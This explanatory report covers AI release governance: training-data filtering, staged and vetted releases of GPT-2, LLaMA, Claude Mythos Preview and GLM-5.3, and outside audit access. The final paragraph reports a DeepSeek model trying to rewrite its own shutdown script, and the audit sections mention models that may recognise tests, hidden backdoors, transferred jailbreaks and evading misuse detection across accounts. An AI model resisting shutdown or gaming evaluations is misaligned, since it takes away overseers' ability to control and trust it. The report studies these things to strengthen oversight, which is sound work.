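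Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes open-weight models, was similarly cautious in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026). It expressed interest in reducing dangerous abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, either by selecting the training data or by intervening afterwards, but called this "an active research question rather than an established solution". The company based its decision to publish its Inkling models on test results, including a worst-case fine-tuning study, and on a comparison with existing open-weight models. That comparison also matters for filtering, which offers little protection if people can already download an equally capable unfiltered model.

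### Checking a filter when the data stay private

Evo 2's exclusions are easy to check because Arc Institute published the training dataset, which anyone can search for the viruses that the developers say they left out. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update a year after the release, counted more than 48,000 downloads of the dataset. Most developers of language models keep their data private, so outsiders need other evidence of what was removed.

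The developer can at least publish its definition of hazardous material, the filter's code and threshold, and the share of documents removed. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none said precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

Outsiders with the weights can test whether the ability is missing. A low score doesn't prove that the developer filtered the training data, since it could have suppressed the knowledge after training. To tell the difference, Deep Ignorance suggests fine-tuning the model on harmless text and testing it again. If its score on hazardous knowledge rises sharply, the model probably had the knowledge all along. If the score doesn't, filtering is more plausible, though a better method of suppression could produce the same result.

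An examiner could also inspect the filtered data on the developer's own machines, but a random sample could miss many hazardous documents. If 0.03 per cent of the documents were hazardous, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 10,000 would be 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. An examiner who finds none can therefore conclude that the true share is probably below 0.03 per cent, but in a set of 300 million documents, that share would be 90,000 documents. The examiner would do better to search for particular subjects, and to plant known hazardous documents in a copy of the unfiltered data to see how many the filter catches.

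The examiner would still have to trust that the developer trained the model on the data it showed. Casper and colleagues list "proof of training", methods to verify how a developer trained a model, among the techniques that need more research. Auditors could replay the training, as they can for OPEN-1B, but if the dataset is private, they would have to do so under the developer's supervision.

### Who keeps the unfiltered version

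A developer that filters its training data may still have an unfiltered model. It needs one to compare with the filtered model and measure what the filter removed, and legitimate users such as vaccine laboratories may want the missing knowledge. An unfiltered small research model poses little risk, and O'Brien and colleagues published theirs alongside the filtered ones. For a very capable model, the unfiltered weights would be worth stealing. The developer could delete them after the comparison, or make the comparison only on smaller models.

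Roland and colleagues propose a method called GRAM that produces both versions in one training run. They add a small removable module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while changes to the rest of the network are limited. Deleting the module removes most of what the model learned from those papers. With four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, one run gives 16 possible combinations of modules to keep or delete.

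In tests on models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a GRAM module worked about as well as filtering. Deletion also resisted fine-tuning about as well, but the attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the amount used in Deep Ignorance. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, hasn't used the method in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

With GRAM, a developer could publish the weights without the virology module and run the complete model on its own servers for approved laboratories. Anyone who obtained the module could add it to the published weights, so the developer would have to guard it as carefully as a closed model.

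O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could serve trusted users without an unfiltered version. Because filtered models can use information in the prompt, the provider could keep the hazardous papers in a separate database and let the model search it only for those users. The provider could then correct the database, record who consulted it and withdraw access.

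## Releasing in stages and to vetted users first

A developer that isn't sure whether a model is safe to publish can widen access one step at a time. It can stop or reverse the early steps, for example by holding back a larger version or closing accounts, but it can't take back published weights. Staging is therefore useful only if the developer learns what it needs to know before publishing them.

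### Three ways to divide a release

- **By model size.** The developer publishes a small version first and larger ones later. How people use the small version gives some warning of what they might do with the large one, but the small version may lack the ability that makes the large one dangerous.
- **By group of users.** Selected people get the model before everyone else, such as companies that maintain important software. Much depends on whether they receive the weights or only use the model on the developer's servers.
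- **By type of access.** The developer hosts the model first, perhaps lets customers fine-tune it remotely, and publishes the weights last. While it hosts the model, it can fix faults and watch for abuse. But its filters also hide from it what people would do without them.

A developer can combine these. Z.ai staged GLM-5.3 by group and by type of access at once.

### What the time between stages is for

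The time between two stages can serve three purposes, and each needs its own evidence before the developer moves on.

| Purpose | Reason to open the next stage | Reason to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in the model | Worst-case tests of the exact weights stay below a limit set in advance, and testers have almost stopped finding serious problems | Testers keep finding new serious problems |
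| Letting defenders repair their systems | Users have installed fixes for most of the serious flaws the model can find | The list of unfixed flaws keeps growing |
| Watching for misuse | Investigators who would probably have noticed serious misuse have found little | They have found it, or have no good way to look |

The number of faults testers find each week gives a rough idea of how many are left. Suppose they find 40 serious faults in the first week, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. If the number keeps halving, they will find about 10 more in total. Stopping after the second week would have left about 20. This estimate is too low if the testers have run out of ideas, so it helps to bring in a new team and see whether the weekly count rises.

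The number of flaws found is a poor measure of how far repairs have progressed, because nobody knows how many flaws there are. A better check is to have a separate team search the same programs with a similar model and count how many of the flaws it finds already have fixes. If 80 per cent do, an attacker using that model could probably exploit about a fifth of the flaws they found, and more on machines whose owners haven't installed the fixes.

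Whatever the purpose of a stage, the developer should write down before it begins which results would delay the next stage. Otherwise the developer will be judging the results when it most wants to publish.

### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it. The company feared that people would use the largest version for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published the smallest version first.

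| Date in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Between releases, OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no direct evidence that anyone had done so. Those who discussed it seemed to understand little about machine learning. A skilled state agency wouldn't have announced its plans on a public forum, so OpenAI could learn something about amateurs this way but hardly anything about governments.

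OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. The largest version's text was only slightly more convincing than that of the next largest, which was a reason to think that publishing the largest version would add little risk. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their ideologies.

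OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95 per cent of the time. If few posts come from GPT-2, however, most of the posts such a detector flags could be written by people. Suppose it misclassifies 5 per cent of both GPT-2 and human text, and 100 of 10,000 posts come from GPT-2. It will catch 95 of them, but it will also flag 495 posts that people wrote.

Meanwhile, other people were rebuilding the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had built his own version, but decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They had recreated the training text from OpenAI's description and estimated the cost at about $50,000.

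So the staging kept a model of this size from the public for six months rather than nine, because for the last 75 days people could already get one elsewhere. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

Before August, evidence could have changed OpenAI's decision about releasing the largest GPT-2 model. OpenAI hadn't promised a date, and it had listed the factors it would weigh, including signs of misuse and the likelihood that others would replicate the model. If it had found a large propaganda campaign in June, it could have waited, but by October waiting would have made little difference. It is also hard to know how much the staged release contributed to the lack of misuse, since GPT-2's text wandered off the subject so often that it may have been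 of little use to propagandists.

### LLaMA: weights for approved researchers

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil-society groups and company laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. On 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan.

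Meta asked websites to remove copies, but said it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Better vetting could have made a leak less likely, but the risk would still have grown with the number of people approved. If each recipient has a 0.5 per cent chance of passing the files on, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent, with 50 recipients, and more than 99 per cent with 1,000. Meta later reported that it had received over 100,000 requests for access.

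The week of restricted access achieved almost nothing. It was too short for researchers to finish a serious study, and even if one of them had found a dangerous ability within days, Meta couldn't have recalled the files it had already sent out. Other people quickly built on the model. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran it on a laptop. On 13 March a Stanford team showed that it could fine-tune the smallest version into a fairly good assistant for less than $600.

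Meta responded in July 2023 by publishing the weights of Llama 2 for anyone who accepted the licence, including most companies. Meta was at least more honest this time about who would get the files. Giving weights to a large vetted group is so close to publishing them that a developer should apply the same tests before doing either.

### Claude Mythos Preview: use without the weights

Anthropic avoided LLaMA's weakness by letting selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview without giving them a copy. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. Instead, it launched Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations used the model to look for flaws in their own and other important software. Quartz (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia,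 Cisco and JPMorgan among them.

This interval was meant for fixing software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic added that software security was now limited by how quickly people could confirm, report and fix flaws, and no longer by finding them.

By the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, but only 97 had confirmed fixes, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. That is 6 per cent after about six weeks. The Alliance also compares the 97 fixes with all 10,000 flaws and gets less than 1 per cent. That figure probably understates the share fixed, because the 97 includes only flaws reported to open-source projects and not those Apple or Microsoft fixed in their own products. Many of the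 reports may also have been only days old.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the data. He wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that Anthropic was refusing to release details, and that Mythos was not better than other models at finding flaws. There is good reason to keep an unfixed flaw secret, because publishing it would show attackers where to look. That reason doesn't apply to totals, such as how many flaws each type of partner had fixed and how long it took, which outsiders need to judge whether the interval is working.

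Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that on 2 June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. The expansion probably helped ease the shortage of people to fix flaws, as well as adding people to find them, because an organisation that scans its own code can usually fix it too.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, and in Anthropic's tests that model built exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview. By then, the first partners had had access to Mythos Preview for 143 days, and those who joined in June for at most 87. According to Fasano and colleagues, this gave defenders a head start that had now ended. Anthropic might have expected a longer one in April, because AISI had measured a longer gap between closed and open models on cyber tasks through most of 2025.

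Of the four developers, Anthropic had the most freedom to act on what it learned. It could admit more organisations, remove one that abused the model, or tighten the filters. Its decision in June followed a progress report. But it couldn't choose when the interval ended, because that depended on Z.ai.

### GLM-5.3: two weeks between service and weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and opened it to subscribers the same day. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported that the weights would follow within two weeks. The research firm SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai as saying they would be "publicly available soon in two weeks".

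Z.ai waited because the model was skilled at cyberattacks. The company wrote in GLM-5.3's model card that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later training. This ability was partly deliberate, since Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that Z.ai was surprised by how much better the model became at exploiting them.

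During the two weeks, Z.ai evaluated the model with selected security partners. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that subscribers could use GLM-5.3 for ordinary work, but only those partners and verified users could use its most sensitive cyber functions. Z.ai also invited open-source maintainers to have a GLM model scan their code.

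Z.ai released the weights on schedule on 28 August. In its announcement, which IT之家 reprinted, the company said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber abilities.

A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds, and took it as a sign that Chinese practice was becoming more sophisticated. That seems fair, because Z.ai had strong commercial reasons to publish at once. Its shares had risen more than 2,000 per cent between January and late June, largely because of GLM-5.2, and according to KrASIA they fell 3.6 per cent on the day it announced GLM-5.3.

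The effect of the delay is harder to establish. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Of these, only the refusal training could be part of the weights themselves, and Irregular recorded no refusals when it later tested the weights.

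The model card gives no results from the safety evaluation. Its scores for finding flaws and building attacks are the same as those Z.ai announced on 14 August. Either the extra work didn't change these abilities or Z.ai didn't measure them again. Cornelißen concluded that outsiders can't judge what the company achieved in the two weeks.

They also can't tell whether any result would have stopped the release. Z.ai had promised the weights before the evaluation was finished, and it didn't publish a limit that the model had to stay under. According to Axios, it acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people used or modified the model after release. Governments and companies still got two weeks' warning that anyone would soon be able to download a model with these abilities, and they could try it through the hosted service in the meantime.

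### The case for staging

Thinking Machines gives the fullest argument for releasing in stages. Defenders need to work with capable models to learn how to protect themselves, but wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse the model. Staging lets defenders start first. The company suggests monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and vetting of defenders as intermediate steps, and says the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each one.

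The right time to publish a model depends on the world as well as on the model. A model that would be dangerous today may be fairly safe in a year, once people have fixed the flaws it can find. It could also become more dangerous if someone builds a tool that makes it much more useful to attackers. Thinking Machines also warns that the stages have to move quickly, because what defenders learn from one model soon goes out of date.

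The argument applies mainly to stronger models than Inkling, whose weights the company has already published.

A column published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to concentrate on securing their systems. Bad actors will plausibly get such models in the end, given how quickly open weights followed Mythos Preview. But that is a weak argument against staged release, which is meant to give defenders time to prepare on the assumption that others will eventually get the ability.

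### Whether two weeks is enough

Two weeks is too short to repair most software. If maintainers fixed 6 per cent of the reported Glasswing flaws in about 45 days, they would fix about 2 per cent in 14 days at the same rate. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, so about 48 would have been fixed by the time the weights came out. The true number could easily be several times higher, because Glasswing's reports arrived throughout the 45 days, but it would still be a small share.

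A fix also has to be installed before it protects anyone. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, thinks that AI can now find and fix flaws faster than people can, and that installing the fixes on everyone's machines is the hard part. A phone may update itself overnight, while a hospital scanner may need an engineer's visit.

A short interval can still be long enough for a limited task. Two weeks might let a browser company fix the ten worst flaws, or let testers finish a planned set of attacks on the model. The developer should then describe the interval as time for that task, not as time for defenders to get ready.

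Waiting longer protects nobody once someone else has published an equivalent model, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. Z.ai probably had some time before this happened, because the leading open-weight rival, Kimi K3, was well behind GLM-5.3 at building attacks.

### Who gets in first

Vetting tends to favour large firms. The Glasswing partners that Quartz names are among the richest companies in the world, and the website Tech Jacks Solutions objects that most security teams have no way to join the coalition. An attacker who later gets a similar model can target a town council or small software firm that never had the chance to check its own systems.

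One reason to favor large companies is that fixing a flaw in Windows or Chrome protects people who have never heard of the project. Large companies are also easier to check and have more to lose if they break the rules. Small open-source projects without access also benefited, because Anthropic reported flaws to their maintainers. But a volunteer who receives 20 serious reports in a month may have no time to deal with them, and would probably prefer a model that also writes the fixes.

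Restrictions can shut out legitimate defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because American models had declined to help. Cornelißen mentions a maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in his own program.

Secrecy among early users can also be a problem. Quartz reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US Congress, argued that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks. A bank in the programme might find a flaw in software that thousands of other banks use, and those banks would be safer if it could tell them how to protect themselves.

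A developer can reduce these problems by reserving places for small organisations, reporting flaws together with proposed fixes, and letting people apply under published criteria. Vetting can also continue after the first stage, but only if the model's weights stay private. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

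### Promising a date in advance

A fixed release date puts pressure on testers. If they find something worrying late in testing, the company has to choose between releasing the system anyway and explaining to customers and investors why it broke a promise. The company may also be tempted to plan only tests that will finish in time.

Setting a date also has advantages. Defenders know how long they have, and the developer can't restrict a model to its favoured customers forever while calling this a safety measure. Z.ai could have kept most of these advantages by announcing that it would publish no earlier than 28 August, and only if the final weights scored below a stated limit in tests. It could also have let an outside group confirm the result.

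### Signs that a stage is only a delay

None of these signs proves bad faith, but each is a reason to doubt that the interval could affect the outcome:

- The developer has announced the final date but no result that would move it.
- It tests or strengthens the hosted service, although it is about to publish the weights without those protections.
- The people with early access can't repair anything, or the interval is far shorter than the repairs would take.
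- Nobody is looking for misuse, or those who are looking would be unlikely to notice it.
- Many people already have the weights, so the developer couldn't stop even if it wanted to.
- An equally capable model is already available for download.
- When the interval ends, the developer publishes the model but doesn't report what it found or what it changed.

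## Giving outside examiners access when weights stay private

A developer that keeps its weights private can still let outsiders examine the model. It can give them accounts on its servers, invite them to its offices or show them its records. How much the examiners can find out depends on which of these the developer allows.

### Levels of access

| What the examiner gets | A check this allows | A check it doesn't allow |
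|---|---|---|
| Queries | Whether the model helps with a list of dangerous requests | Whether it has a hidden trigger that nobody has tried |
| Output probabilities | How likely the model is to give a particular rare answer | Whether further training would bring out a suppressed ability |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | What the model can do once it stops refusing | Which internal process produces a behaviour |
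| Internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input | Whether the model internally distinguishes one kind of user from another | Whether its safeguards survive changes to the weights |
| Full weights on the developer's premises | Whether the model withstands the strongest known attacks | Whether the developer followed its own safety rules |
| Documents and staff | Which tests the developer ran and what it did about the results | How the model answers a request that nobody has tested |

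If the interface shows output probabilities, which are how likely the model is to choose each token, an examiner can calculate the chance of a rare answer without waiting for it to appear. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An examiner who asks 1,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it, and would need about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. With output probabilities, the examiner can instead multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, the result is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000. This works only for wordings that the examiner thinks of checking.

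Evaluators often call query access "black-box", partial access "grey-box" and full access "white-box", but they draw the lines in different places. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the examiner's own data as grey-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists fine-tuning only under white-box access or something close to it. It also treats access to training data and documents as a separate category, so a person with the full weights may still lack it. A report that mentions only "white-box access" therefore leaves out a lot, and a list of what the examiner could do is more informative.

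### Shevlane's case for structured access

Structured access means letting people use or study a model through a controlled interface. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information, which people can copy and alter, and a tool, which they can use. A developer that hosts the model can offer the tool without handing over the information.

He argues that choosing which information to publish is a poor way to control a technology with both good and bad uses, because users learn either too little to use it at all or enough to use it however they like. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to write anything, but people who looked for a substitute could find one online.

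Under structured access, the developer limits who may use the model, for what, and how much. It also sets limits to stop people from escaping these restrictions by altering or rebuilding the model. Shevlane suggested quotas on queries to stop people from copying a model through its answers. Quotas have turned out to be weak protection, since people trying to copy Claude this way spread their queries over thousands of fraudulent accounts.

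Outside researchers can still study a model whose weights stay private. For example, a researcher could write a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer could run it and send back the results. Shevlane also proposed a central organisation to host models for many developers and decide who may do what with each.

One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane replies that publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it but gives the public no say in how others use it. He adds that wide availability can favour people who are already powerful. For example, employers can use AI surveillance systems to monitor their staff, who can't monitor them in the same way.

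This is a good answer to the claim that open release is automatically democratic. It is less reassuring about scrutiny, because the company still decides who may examine the system. Shevlane proposes that governments or independent bodies set a minimum level of access for researchers.

### What researchers need

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers to try to determine the minimum access outside examiners should have.

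In 26 of the 37 papers from company laboratories, the researchers studied only models their own organisation had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers did this, and most of the other academic papers used models with public weights. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' abilities or safety relied entirely on a hosted interface. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model works inside, relied entirely on one.

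Seven of the interviewees, all from universities, said that access largely determined which projects they took on. The papers don't include projects that researchers abandoned for lack of access.

Eight complained that they knew too little about the models they were studying. One published paper attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method, but its author later learned that the developer hadn't used that method on the model. The paper's observations were still correct, but its explanation was useless.

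Bucknall and Trager recommend a special research interface that offers:

- clear information about each model's size, training and data;
- output probabilities and control over how the model picks its words;
- old versions that stay available after new ones come out;
- fine-tuning, with details of how it works;
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

None of these requires the weights to leave the developer's servers, but the list leaves out the ability to read and change activations, which interpretability researchers often need. The interviewees disagreed about how soon interpretability methods would be reliable enough to make this access essential for safety testing.

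### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than queries. Nobody can try every input, so an examiner can easily miss a backdoor or a rare failure. An examiner who can only send queries also can't tell the model's own behavior from the effect of its filters. And a developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault.

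An examiner with a model's weights can search for failures much more efficiently, by calculating which small change to an input would push the model furthest towards a bad answer instead of guessing. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on open models, then tried them on the closed ones. Examiners without a model's weights can therefore make up for part of that disadvantage, as long as similar open models exist.

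Access to activations can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit conservative or liberal users. An examiner who can only query the model can compare its answers to a limited number of questions. Access to activations also lets the examiner train a small program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal numbers. If the program fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, though the program may be too weak to detect it.

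*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for query access because queries produce direct evidence of how the system behaves in use, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk of a leak than deeper access. The paper treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the two papers' titles suggest.

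In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. That is reasonable for source code, which reveals little about how a trained model behaves, but it isn't a good reason to refuse access to activations or weights.

Queries are enough to check many claims about a hosted product, such as how often it refuses a certain kind of request. But like other tests, they can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in tests by Apollo Research, a British organisation that checks models for deception, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

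### How outside evaluators worked in 2025 and 2026

Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that go wrong. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that the evaluators didn't test.

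*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes outside evaluation up to January 2026. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few could read the model's written reasoning, use versions trained without refusals, see some internal documents or, in one case, interview a member of staff. They rarely if ever received training data or access to the model's internals.

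Even query access was often unreliable. Some companies limited evaluators to very few requests, changed the model halfway through a test, or switched to a weaker version at busy times without telling anyone. Many also wouldn't commit to keeping the evaluators' questions out of their training data. Training on those questions could make them useless for testing later models.

Evaluators' right to publish depended on confidential contracts that companies negotiated separately with each of them. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testing without naming the testers. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had a better arrangement when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It saw an unredacted version of the evidence and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. In another case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's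 findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. The assurance had some value, but METR couldn't verify it.

Donations and payments from AI companies fund most private evaluators, while governments fund AISI and CAISI. An evaluator that accepts no money from a company still needs that company's goodwill to get access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues compare this with financial auditing before the Enron scandal, when auditors depended heavily on a few large clients. Insurers, a regulator or an industry-wide levy could pay instead, but there is little evidence yet on which would work best.

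*Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors who work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo. They have first-hand experience of these problems, but their organisations would also gain from more demand for audits.

The following spring, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) still found no widely accepted account of which access each kind of test requires. Their report from the British defence institute RUSI, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which Google supported, attributes this partly to fear of leaks. Developers restrict access because they can't judge the security risk, and evaluators then can't do their work properly.

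### Examining a model without copying it

Examiners can avoid some of that risk by working in a locked room at the developer's offices, on machines with no outside connection. More than 300 nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency accept similar conditions. Casper and colleagues also point out that a developer's own staff may be a greater risk than examiners, because rival companies regularly try to hire staff away.

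Technical methods let examiners work remotely. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) call the basic difficulty the "copy problem": a person who receives information can usually do what they like with it. The solution is to send the examiner's question to the data and return only the answer.

With remote queries, the examiner writes a program using made-up data in the same format as the real data. The owner checks the program, runs it on the real data and sends back the result. For example, an examiner could count how many training documents mention a certain virus without reading any of them.

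Results can still give away secrets. If someone asks how many people in a medical dataset have an illness, and then asks again with one person left out, the difference reveals whether that person has it. A technique called differential privacy prevents this by adding a little random noise to each answer. Researchers have also used a hosted model's output probabilities to work out parts of its design.

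A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents stay hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer loads the weights, the evaluator loads the test questions, and both receive only the result they agreed on. Because the developer never sees the questions, it can't train on them. The chip can produce a cryptographic record of which program it ran, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust the developer to report the result honestly. The evaluator still needs proof that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use.

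People have tried both methods on a small scale. Bluemke and colleagues describe plans by the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against extremist content online, to let outsiders study recommendation systems at Twitter and Microsoft with remote-query software from the non-profit OpenMined. The trial eventually went ahead at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and the video site Dailymotion. Outside researchers analysed private data there without taking copies.

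OpenMined also tested an enclave with Anthropic and AISI in 2024, using the old public model GPT-2 in place of Claude. The evaluation worked, but GPT-2 is much smaller than current models. Charnock and colleagues say that these tools probably need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for large models, and that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

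### What commitments and laws require

The main national commitment in the United States is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. On 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December each would set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same.

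*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports no penalty for missing the December 31 deadline for hiring auditors. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), so they will be choosing auditors before the standards are due. A company can also meet the December deadline by signing a contract, whether it gives the auditor ordinary query access or the full weights. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

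Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls this the first such requirement in any American state.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to give independent evaluators enough access, information, time and resources. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely, and companies may be excused from outside evaluation if they can't find a qualified evaluator. That exception could matter, because Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on this kind of evaluation.

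They also propose four levels of assurance to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice. If a law requires an "audit" without specifying a level, a company could satisfy it with an audit at the lowest level.

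### Chosen auditors and uninvited examiners

| | A few chosen auditors | Many uninvited examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | They need the developer's permission, and often its money | They choose their own questions, but the developer can close their accounts |
| Depth | They may see internals, documents and staff | They usually have only queries |
| Speed | They can start before release, but often have only days | They start after release and can continue for as long as the model is available |
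| Risk of leakage | It rises with each person who has deep access | They hold no private files, but may publish ways around the safeguards |

Having many outside examiners can make up for their limited access when a fault shows in the model's answers. Suppose three chosen auditors each have a 40 per cent chance of finding the fault, and 200 outsiders each have a 1 per cent chance. If they all search independently, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one auditor finds it (1 − 0.6³) and an 87 per cent chance that at least one outsider does (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). But if the fault is visible only in the activations or the company's records, the outsiders have almost no chance, however many of them there are.

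Uninvited examiners can also better test whether a company catches misuse. If the company knows an account belongs to an auditor, it may exempt that account from its usual limits and bans. An uninvited researcher who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts across several accounts gets the same treatment as a criminal. But this kind of testing usually breaks the terms of service, so the researcher may lose access or face legal action.

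Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith research. It also asks for stable model versions, quick appeals for researchers whose accounts are blocked, and an independent body to run a programme of deeper access, so that the company doesn't choose everyone who examines its models.

A safe harbour needs conditions, because a criminal can also claim to be doing research. Brundage and colleagues would protect only people who follow established good practice. A developer could, for example, require researchers to report any serious flaw privately before publishing it. It could also require them to register their accounts with an independent body that withholds their names from the developer, so that the developer still tests its defences on people it can't recognise.

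## Setting a release rule and applying it

A developer should write its rule for publishing a model before the model is finished, because some options disappear early. For example, it can only remove hazardous text from the training data before training begins. A written rule also helps other people notice if the developer later explains away a worrying result because it wants to publish.

### DeepSeek's three levels

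On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a release rule on its website. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists the four kinds of risk the rule covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

DeepSeek approves its hosted service and its published weights separately, so a model cleared for its website doesn't automatically qualify for download, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. Concordia AI's November test of a DeepSeek model suggests why this matters. The model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down 40 per cent of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12 per cent of the time with them.

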